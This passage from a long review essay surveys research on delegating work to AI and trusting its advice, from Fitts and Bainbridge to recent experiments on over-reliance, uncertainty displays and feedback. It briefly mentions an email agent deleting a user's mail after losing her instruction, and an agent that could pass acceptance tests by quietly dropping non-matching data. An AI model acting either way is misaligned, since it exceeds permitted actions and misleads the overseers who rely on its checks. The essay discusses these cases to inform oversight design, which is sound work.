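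Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are known or could be found out. In a large-world problem, some of the outcomes, or even the goals, are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Calibrating trust requires a standard of correctness, that the standard stay the same, and that the options and aims be settled. Large-world problems may meet none of these conditions. The AI can even change the standard during the conversation by changing what the person wants.

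Benk and Sokol also distinguish three levels of decision. At the lowest level, a person chooses among options. At the middle level, the person picks a strategy for choosing, such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to somebody else. At the top level, the person settles what the goals, options and criteria are. Accepting an AI's recommendation is a form of delegating, so the question of whether to trust the AI arises only after the person has chosen to delegate. Benk and Sokol propose that AI systems should help people at the upper two levels too, by working out with them what is uncertain and what matters.

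The hiker example only weakly supports the criticism. Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, and the hiker's goal was to get down safely. He treated a tool that was reliable about distance as a guide to safety, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity. The older theory can therefore describe his mistake. But it can't justify the common practice in experiments of counting how often people agree with an AI and calling the result trust or appropriate reliance, so the criticism of that practice holds.

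A harder case is a nurse who asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad. What it tells her about visa rules and the tax on her salary is small-world. These are matters of fact, an error could cost her thousands, and the checking rule applies unchanged. But whether she should go has no answer key, so there is no p, and her view of what would count as a mistake may shift as she talks. Large-world decisions involve many small-world claims, so calibrated trust is necessary for making them well but not sufficient.

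Benk and Sokol largely accept this. They say that trust is still relevant and that they are criticising its use as a general-purpose framework. They also concede that people will resist calling a decision good if it ended in a head injury. Their alternative is an untested sketch, and they offer no way to score how well someone has framed a problem. For interactional intelligence, the lack of a scoring method matters more than the dispute over the word "trust". The abilities they emphasise resemble what Moldoveanu and Siemens call objective refinement and what Tankelevitch and colleagues call self-awareness. A person could be strong in both and show neither on a test of true-or-false claims like the ones Ana and Ben worked through.

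## Theories of dividing work between people and machines

Psychologists first tried to divide tasks systematically between people and machines in work on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people and machines did well, to help an American agency plan its future equipment. Engineers call this comparison the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Read literally, it implies that each task should go to whichever does it better.

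| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
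| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Machines can now do much of what the left-hand column lists as human strengths. Language models recall relevant facts from huge stores of text, improvise, and infer general rules from examples. They are also less consistent at routine work than older machines. Fitts and colleagues expected their list to become outdated, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". By 1962 Fitts himself thought making a list had been a trap.

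Fitts and colleagues' advice about monitoring has lasted better. They thought that having a person watch an automatic system for trouble was one of the worst ways to keep anyone alert. A controller who has to take over in an emergency must already have been following the traffic for some time. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that prevents controllers from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Similarly, denying Summer Yue's email agent permission to delete would have protected her inbox even after the software lost her instruction.

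They also noticed that a division of labour can stop people learning. In most control centres, new flight progress boards hid the controller's work from the assistant, so the assistant had little chance to learn the job by watching. The agency faced the prospect of setting up special schools to replace training that had cost almost nothing.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

Designers who automate a plant leave its operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this gives people an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and removes the practice they need to do them. Operators are usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

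Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new target value with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner, and he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to learn.

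Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. Even a fully attentive operator can't verify such a computer's decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

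She cites evidence that computers can either improve performance or make it worse. In one study, performance was worse with a computer's assistance because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to office work. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, whereas a lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted contract can take an hour over it or ask a colleague. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. But the lawyer can still get out of practice, and may still have to judge work that is better than her own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports that technology had become faster and more reliable in the three decades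 after Bainbridge's paper, but the ironies remained. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, applies her observations to AI agents that do office work while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong, the arrangement Fitts and colleagues warned against.

Her remedies would be simple to adopt. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, and that automatic systems fail obviously instead of hiding a developing fault. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For someone who writes reports with AI, the first remedy might mean drafting every fifth report without it.

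### Levels of automation

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the choice between person and machine with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person decides and acts without help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

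They also split a task into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Yue wanted a high level for reading and sorting her mail and level 5 for deleting it. When the software lost her instruction, deletion moved to level 7 or higher without her choosing it. Chatbot users often set the level with a sentence, whereas in a control room engineers build it into the equipment.

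Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to ask first how a proposed level of automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how much harm its errors would do. They accepted high automation of gathering and analysing information if it was reliable, and were more cautious about decisions in which a mistake could be dangerous. Automating analysis with language models needs more caution than this suggests. An AI summary of a job applicant's file that omits the one bad reference nearly determines the hiring decision, even though a manager formally makes it.

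### Drafting and fact-checking

The scale describes how a person and a machine might share a task, but not how to calculate whether sharing is worthwhile. Economists do this using comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work.

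Moldoveanu and Siemens associate comparative advantage with an older view, in which working with computers only meant dividing tasks correctly between people and machines. They point out that people now also design tests for the machine's output and are ultimately responsible for it. But the older view can account for this if the calculation of comparative advantage includes the work of reviewing that output.

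Suppose a writer has to draft and fact-check a report. She can draft it in 60 minutes. An AI system can draft it in 2 minutes and she can review the draft in 25, so handing over the drafting saves 33 minutes. She can check the facts in 20 minutes. The system can check them in 1 minute, but she then needs 30 to review its work, because she has to open the same sources and also work out how the system interpreted them. Handing over the fact-checking therefore adds 11 minutes.

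The system drafts 30 times as fast as the writer and checks facts 20 times as fast. If she hands over both tasks because the system is better at both, the report takes 58 minutes, compared with 47 if she hands over only the drafting. The usual argument from comparative advantage assumes that both workers' time is scarce, but the system's time is plentiful. She would hand over everything if reviewing its work didn't use up her own scarce attention.

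The next table shows what happens when the figures change. It assumes that the finished report is equally good in every case.

| Change | Handing over drafting | Handing over fact-checking | Best split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saves 33 min | Loses 11 min | System drafts, writer checks facts | 47 min |
| System works twice as fast | Saves 34 min | Loses 10.5 min | The same | 46 min |
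| System shows the source passage beside each claim, so reviewing the fact-check takes 12 min | Saves 33 min | Saves 7 min | System does both | 40 min |
| Report is for a court, so reviewing the draft takes 70 min | Loses 12 min | Loses 11 min | Writer does both | 80 min |

A faster model changes almost nothing, while cheaper review moves a whole task. A more accurate model helps in another way, because fewer of its outputs fail review and leave the writer to do the task herself. If a is the system's time, r the review time, m the time she would need alone and f the share of outputs that fail, handing over saves time when

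a + r < (1 − f) × m

Drafting passes this test if fewer than 55% of drafts fail. With the 12-minute review, fact-checking passes if fewer than 35% of results fail. On average, a model that fails half the time would add 3 minutes to her work on each report, and one that fails a tenth of the time would save her 5. With the original 30-minute review, even a model that never failed would add time, unless its record justified a lighter review under the checking rule.

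### Handing over a task changes what remains

These sums treat drafting and fact-checking as independent. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) attack this kind of assumption. They argue that lists of who does what can't improve coordination between people and machines, because automation transforms the work and makes people adapt their skills and routines. In their view, people and computers don't have fixed strengths that a designer can add together.

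In the example, the writer could check the facts in 20 minutes partly because she had written the draft and remembered where each claim came from. If the system writes the draft, checking it might take her 35 minutes. The report would then take 62 minutes instead of 47, and handing over the drafting would save 18 minutes instead of 33. If the check took more than 53 minutes, it would be faster for her to write the draft herself.

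The figures also change over time. Suppose that after a year of handing over her drafting, she would need 80 minutes to write a report alone. Handing it over would then appear to save 53 minutes instead of 33, even though the system had not improved. A manager who saw only these figures would conclude that the arrangement was working better.

Dekker and Woods would ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of who does what. Asking this here leads to an improvement that a list would miss. The system could record the source of each claim as it drafts, which might bring the fact-check back to 20 minutes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related point that designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, although few of their procedures and automatic systems would work without it.

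However well the writer and the system work together, one of them still has to produce the first draft, so the old question of how to divide the work remains. The objection is more useful as a warning about measurement. Timing only the task given to the machine usually overstates the machine's benefit, so a fair comparison covers the whole job before and after the handover. Fitts and colleagues, who wrote the original list, recognized such effects in 1951, when they warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control.

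### What a person needs to know

To divide work well, a person needs to know how well and how fast they would do the task themselves, how well the system does it, and how long checking would take. An error in any of these can produce the wrong split. If the writer believed she could draft a report in 25 minutes, she would do it herself and waste 33 minutes. If she guessed that reviewing the fact-check would take 10 minutes, she would hand it over expecting to save 9 minutes and would lose 11.

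The time spent checking is probably the easiest of the three to overlook, since people see the system's 1 minute but seldom time their own review. Timing a few reports done each way would correct this. The system's ability is harder to estimate because it varies between tasks and changes with each new model.

Knowledge of one's own ability depends on practice, a weakness Bainbridge also identified in operators. Someone who no longer writes drafts can only remember how long drafting took and how good the results were. The effort needed to check work also depends on practice, because a reviewer has to know what a correct result looks like. A person can therefore divide work sensibly at first and gradually lose the knowledge needed to do so.

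### Supervising an agent for a day

When an agent works for a day without help, the person can no longer approve each step. If she accepts or rejects only the finished work, she is at level 5 for the result and close to level 10 for the hundreds of decisions behind it. Her work moves to the start and end of the task, as the 2026 research on metacognitive scaffolds predicts for agents that run longer. She chooses the goal, decides where the agent must stop for inspection, and writes acceptance tests, which check the conditions the result must meet.

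Suppose a market analysis would take her 480 minutes. If she delegates it, she spends 30 minutes writing the instructions, 10 at each of two checkpoints and 90 on the final review, 140 in all. The agent's running time doesn't count, because she does other work meanwhile. By the earlier formula, delegating saves her time if fewer than about 70% of the results fail, so even a fairly unreliable agent can be worth using for long tasks. But this holds only if she recognises the failures and can lose a day to one without missing a deadline. For a 20-minute job, writing the instructions would take longer than doing the work herself.

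Checkpoints are most useful after steps that everything else depends on. If an agent begins by choosing 50 companies to study, it might choose badly one time in ten. The person supervising it needs 10 minutes to check the list. If she finds the mistake only in the final review, she wastes 90 minutes, which averages 9 minutes per project. The checkpoint therefore takes slightly more of her time than it saves, but it also prevents the loss of a full day's work one time in ten. Another good place for a checkpoint is just before anything irreversible, such as sending the analysis to a client.

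The 2026 ACCEL framework counts acceptance tests as part of verification. They work best if she writes them before she sees the result, because the standards a fluent report follows can seem reasonable once she has read it. For the market analysis, she might require that revenue figures match the companies' accounts and that every forecast state its assumptions. An agent can pass a test without achieving the test's purpose, for instance by dropping the companies whose figures don't match. It would help to keep some tests from the agent and to read a few sections without a checklist.

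The older theories also apply between checkpoints. People are bad at monitoring tasks such as watching an agent's activity scroll past all afternoon, so automatic limits on spending, deletion and outgoing messages are safer. An agent that reaches a limit can usually stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which is more likely with a market analysis than with an aircraft in flight. If the agent calls a person in the sixth hour, that person will still need time to find out what it has done, as the plant operators did before their shifts. A supervisor with ten agents may have to do this ten times a day.

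## Experiments on when people accept AI advice

Psychologists usually use the judge-advisor design, which they first developed for advice between people, to study whether people accept AI advice. A participant answers, sees advice and answers again, which is the sequence Schemmer and colleagues used. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, picked out the features included in the explanation to show they had read it, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating.

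The researchers record each person's answer before and after the advice, so they can see whose answers the advice changed and in which direction. They also set how often the adviser is right, which nobody can control in an office.

But people at work often see the AI's answer first, as Schoeffer and colleagues object, and committing to an answer beforehand may make participants more careful. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues found that people over-relied on an AI less often when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing its advice. The standard design requires this of every participant, so it may understate over-reliance among people who see the AI's answer first. It also tends to offer two possible answers, so participants either accept the advice or reject it, whereas someone given an AI-drafted report can keep part of it.

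In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used a task closer to office work. They asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment day, and let them request a plan written by ChatGPT. The researchers had deleted a key step from each plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received advice, and those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves. A test with two options could not have shown that people overlook missing steps, because it only gives them stated answers to accept or reject.

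### From avoiding algorithms to preferring them

Early researchers worried that people would ignore good advice from machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than they did. This became known as algorithm aversion. Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

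Recent experiments with chatbots mostly find that people rely more on AI advice than on human advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, on which students in a trial run had scored 47%, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. They relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human ones 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. Reliance on the AI was high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence that it was wrong. People may therefore still rely less on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, as Dietvorst's participants did, but they now trust it much more at the start.

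People don't always follow the advisers they prefer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, and then decided how much of £97 to give to charity. They gave similar amounts after AI advice, human advice or no advice. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave away the full sum all 20 times. The result probably differs from that for the physics questions because nobody can look up how much a person ought to give, so an adviser's knowledge counts for less.

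### Advice that is always wrong

It is hard to tell when people rely too much on AI, because following good advice is sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately making the advice wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always reply "I don't know" or leave the box blank, and they did not have to answer before seeing the advice.

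In the first experiment, 314 people either answered alone or could put each question to the AI. People working alone declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded wrong answers. This time, people working alone declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with the AI.

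The third, fourth and fifth experiments were larger, with 812, 843 and 853 people, and tested whether money would make participants more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The third experiment also asked people how confident they were. The fourth dropped that question, in case it encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments each time. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table gives shares of all six questions.

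| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", alone | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, alone | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9.2% of questions right across the three experiments, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Attempting more questions can't explain this, since extra attempts can only add correct answers, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. Confidence nevertheless rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Among participants who were paid for accuracy, it rose from 38 to 74.

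Payment helped a little. In the third experiment it reduced the average number of questions people put to the AI from 5.4 to 4.9, and in the fourth from 5.3 to 4.5. It raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points each time. It also made them somewhat more willing to say "I don't know" in the last two experiments, though still far less willing than people working alone. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase this willingness less when AI was available, but they found no such difference. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and those without it lost about 3 cents, though both groups would have lost nothing by declining every question.

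Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI response lowers people's threshold for answering, so they answer while knowing less. A simpler account also fits the figures. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. People who are 74% confident should therefore answer, so their mistake is being too confident, and their threshold may not have changed. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people answer with and without AI. The distinction matters for training, because overconfident people need to learn when AI fails, while people with a lowered threshold need to learn to hold back.

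Because the experiments used only wrong advice, they also can't distinguish people who had good reason to trust the AI from people who would accept any answer. That would take a mix of right and wrong advice. Participants never learned which model they were consulting, so those whose usual chatbot does well on film trivia had reason to expect a correct answer. When the researchers tried several stronger models, these were often right on all but the hardest question. If the advice had usually been right, people might even have done better by no longer saying "I don't know", because they would have correctly answered questions they'd otherwise have left blank. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying it as much when the advice is usually right. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up.

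### Advice that is sometimes right

In *Thinking Fast Slow and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked participants to solve seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71% when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. The average of the two is about 51%, so people did slightly better with AI even though it was wrong half the time. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

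Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer without thinking it through. That is hard to establish with these puzzles because the AI's wrong answer was the one that most tempts people anyway, and participants working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some who "followed" the AI may already have had the same wrong answer in mind, but we can't tell how many because participants didn't give their own answer before consulting it. The wrong advice did lower accuracy, to 14 points below what people managed alone.

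Participants who reported more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. In the older experiment that Lee and See cite, however, people who scored high on complacency about automation detected more of its failures. A fluent wrong answer to a puzzle may be easier for a trusting person to miss than a machine that visibly stops working.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% among the others. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice (92% against 88%). Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 among the others. This is a much bigger improvement than a general increase in suspicion would produce. Because the same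 participants received both payment and feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated. On a puzzle without AI, the same treatment raised the success rate from 42% to 64%. Knowing that the last answer was wrong does little to help someone solve the next puzzle, so much of the gain probably came from trying harder.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Users often have only the wording of a single answer to judge it by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can do this. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

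Participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and they were poor at telling which answers were wrong. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, participants rated the correct one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than others did.

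The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Tankelevitch and colleagues had argued, mostly from older research about reasoning, that fluent text would mislead people about its quality. This experiment, which used answers that language models wrote, supports their argument.

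Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy in phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure", which led people to lower their estimates of how likely the AI was to be right. In the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, these estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who also had to answer the questions themselves got no more of them right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose a different answer from the AI's 18% of the time. In those cases, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. People at work can look up the answer or ask a colleague, so wording that matches the AI's confidence may help more there than in the experiments.

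The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now far behind the best systems. The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants' high estimates may partly reflect experience with easier questions, but that doesn't explain why they had such trouble telling which answers were wrong.

### Uncertainty displays and warnings

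Before chatbots, researchers hoped that explanations would let people check an AI's reasoning and reject it when it was bad. By 2021, experiments had found that explanations could be useless or even increase over-reliance. Making people think first looked more promising, but results from Jones and colleagues suggest that it offers limited protection. All their participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before talking to the assistant. When they weren't told who had been right, an assistant that had given only false advice still persuaded them 48% of the time.

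Many researchers have since tried showing people how uncertain the AI is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays work better. Their 192 participants, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, judged an AI's answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of which it had answered wrongly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each uncertain word. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

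| Display | Agreed with the AI | Own final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, by similar amounts when it was right and when it was wrong, as if they had made it more persuasive. Seeing scores for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers, yet they clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches than the group with no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they treated looking at the diagram as a way of checking the answer.

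The uncertainty scores often indicated high confidence in wrong answers, a common problem with such scores, so better ones might have helped. Hard questions were another obstacle. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident but got half of the questions right. In terms of the checking rule, a display can show people where an error is likely, but it does little to raise their chance of catching it.

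Telling people about an AI's weaknesses in advance has had little effect either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could drastically change the prediction.

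This last warning had small and inconsistent effects on people's ratings of single cases, compared with seeing no examples. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers adjusted for existing differences between the groups. Participants' judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, during which they never found out which predictions were correct.

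Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants saw different sets of cases, and these sets accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, though, so this gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. People also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, which casts some doubt on what studies measure when they ask only about trust.

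### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People judge AI advice much better when they find out whether the AI was right. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants watched a one-second animation of moving dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score. They judged whether the claim was correct and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its score meant something different in each.

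| Condition | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers's model also specifies how far each surprise changes baseline trust, b, and sensitivity to the AI's confidence, w. The surprise is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the chance of being right that the person had expected. The revisions are

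new b = b + αᵦ × surprise

new w = w + α_w × surprise × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

The two α values are learning rates, which set how much a single surprise changes a person's expectations of the AI. One applies when the AI was right and the other when it was wrong, and the two can differ.

A typical participant began with baseline trust (b) of 0.60 and sensitivity (w) of 0.69. If the AI stated 90% confidence, she would think it 89% likely to be right. If it turned out to be wrong, the surprise would be −0.89. In the overconfident condition, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so her baseline trust would fall to 0.19 and her sensitivity to 0.59. The next time the AI stated 90% confidence, she would think it 82% likely to be right. If it stated 50%, she would think it 55% likely to be right, down from 65% before the error.

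The learning rates suggest that people adapted sensibly, since their baseline trust changed more after the more informative outcome. With the overconfident AI, that outcome was an error, and with the underconfident AI, it was a correct answer. The model's predictions matched participants' choices on 75% of trials.

The reversed condition was much harder, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, getting no more than 60% right in the last 20 trials. By the end, their sensitivity to the score was close to zero. They had stopped believing the score but had not learned that a high one meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Those who succeeded had changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors.

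Conditions outside the laboratory are less favourable. In this experiment's standard condition, a randomly chosen correct claim would have a higher underlying score than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the internal probabilities of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Participants also had no knowledge of their own to combine with the score, and did only 50 trials in one sitting. Nobody knows whether they would have remembered the lesson a week later or applied it to another system.

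### When feedback helps

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly. Their AI assistants gave either only true advice or only false advice in the first four conversations, and the researchers measured how often participants accepted advice in the fifth. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation accepted advice from the truthful assistant 67% of the time and from the untruthful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not reliable, even though participants could question the assistant and ask for reasons during the five-minute conversations.

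This shows that people can learn to tell a good adviser from a terrible one. It is weaker evidence that they can learn which answers to accept from an adviser that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as AI usually is. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an assistant that had been right half the time was not reliably more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn to judge individual answers, but they had an excellent clue to learn from. Feedback seems to help people rely on AI more accurately when it arrives soon and reveals whether the AI's answer was true, and when some visible feature separates good answers from bad.

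Everyday work often fails on the first two counts. A lawyer may not find out for years whether an AI-drafted clause holds up in a dispute, and by then the firm will be using a different model. An adviser who sends a client an AI-written summary may never hear that it left something out. Even quick results can be ambiguous, as when a sales letter gets no reply.

People learn even more slowly when errors are rare. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. To see 25 errors, a person would need about 500 outputs from a system that is right 95% of the time, and about 2,500 from one that is right 99% of the time. At ten outputs a day, 2,500 outputs would take 250 working days, and the person would still have to recognise every error.

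Some people can check advice against their own knowledge, a source of feedback that the experiments remove. Jones and colleagues cite research on human advisers in which people adjusted to an adviser's quality without being told the answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. An accountant who asks an AI about a tax rule she knows well can tell at once whether the answer is right. But people often ask AI about subjects they don't know, where they can't check the answers this way. Programmers are in a better position than most because they can see when code crashes, though code that runs may still do the wrong thing.

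People can also get feedback by occasionally checking answers at random. Someone who checks only the answers that look doubtful won't learn how often confident, well-written ones are wrong, so she can't tell whether polish is a sign of accuracy.

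## Experiments on judging one's own AI-assisted work

After accepting some of an AI's suggestions and rejecting others, a person has to decide whether the finished work is good enough to send. This is harder than judging a single answer because the quality depends on the AI, the person, and which suggestions the person changed. Researchers usually test this skill by giving people problems with known answers, letting them use AI, and then asking how many they think they got right.

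### Twenty law-school problems

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools. The paper later appeared in a 2026 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window, with a button that copied the question into it. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem, with no upper limit. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

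On average, participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems and thought they had solved 16.50. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best result. ChatGPT by itself averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it.

Much of the overestimation came from overrating ChatGPT. Asked afterwards how many problems it would have solved alone, participants said about 18, but the actual figure was about 14. They correctly judged that their joint score was slightly lower than ChatGPT's alone, but put it at 16 or 17. Telling them ChatGPT's actual score might therefore have corrected much of the error, without any improvement in how they monitor their own thinking.

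Participants also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence 62% of the time on average, close to the 59% to 60% that Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged a model's answers. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence either didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones or tended to be higher for the wrong ones.

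Most people did little that could have helped them judge their own performance. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and taking the answer. The logs contain 11,944 prompts, or 2.4 per problem, but roughly three quarters of them were just the text of the question. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* suggests that requiring several prompts per problem might give people better clues about how they are doing. The researchers have not tested this, and a longer conversation with a model that is confidently wrong could also make people surer of the wrong answer.

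### Does AI make self-assessment worse?

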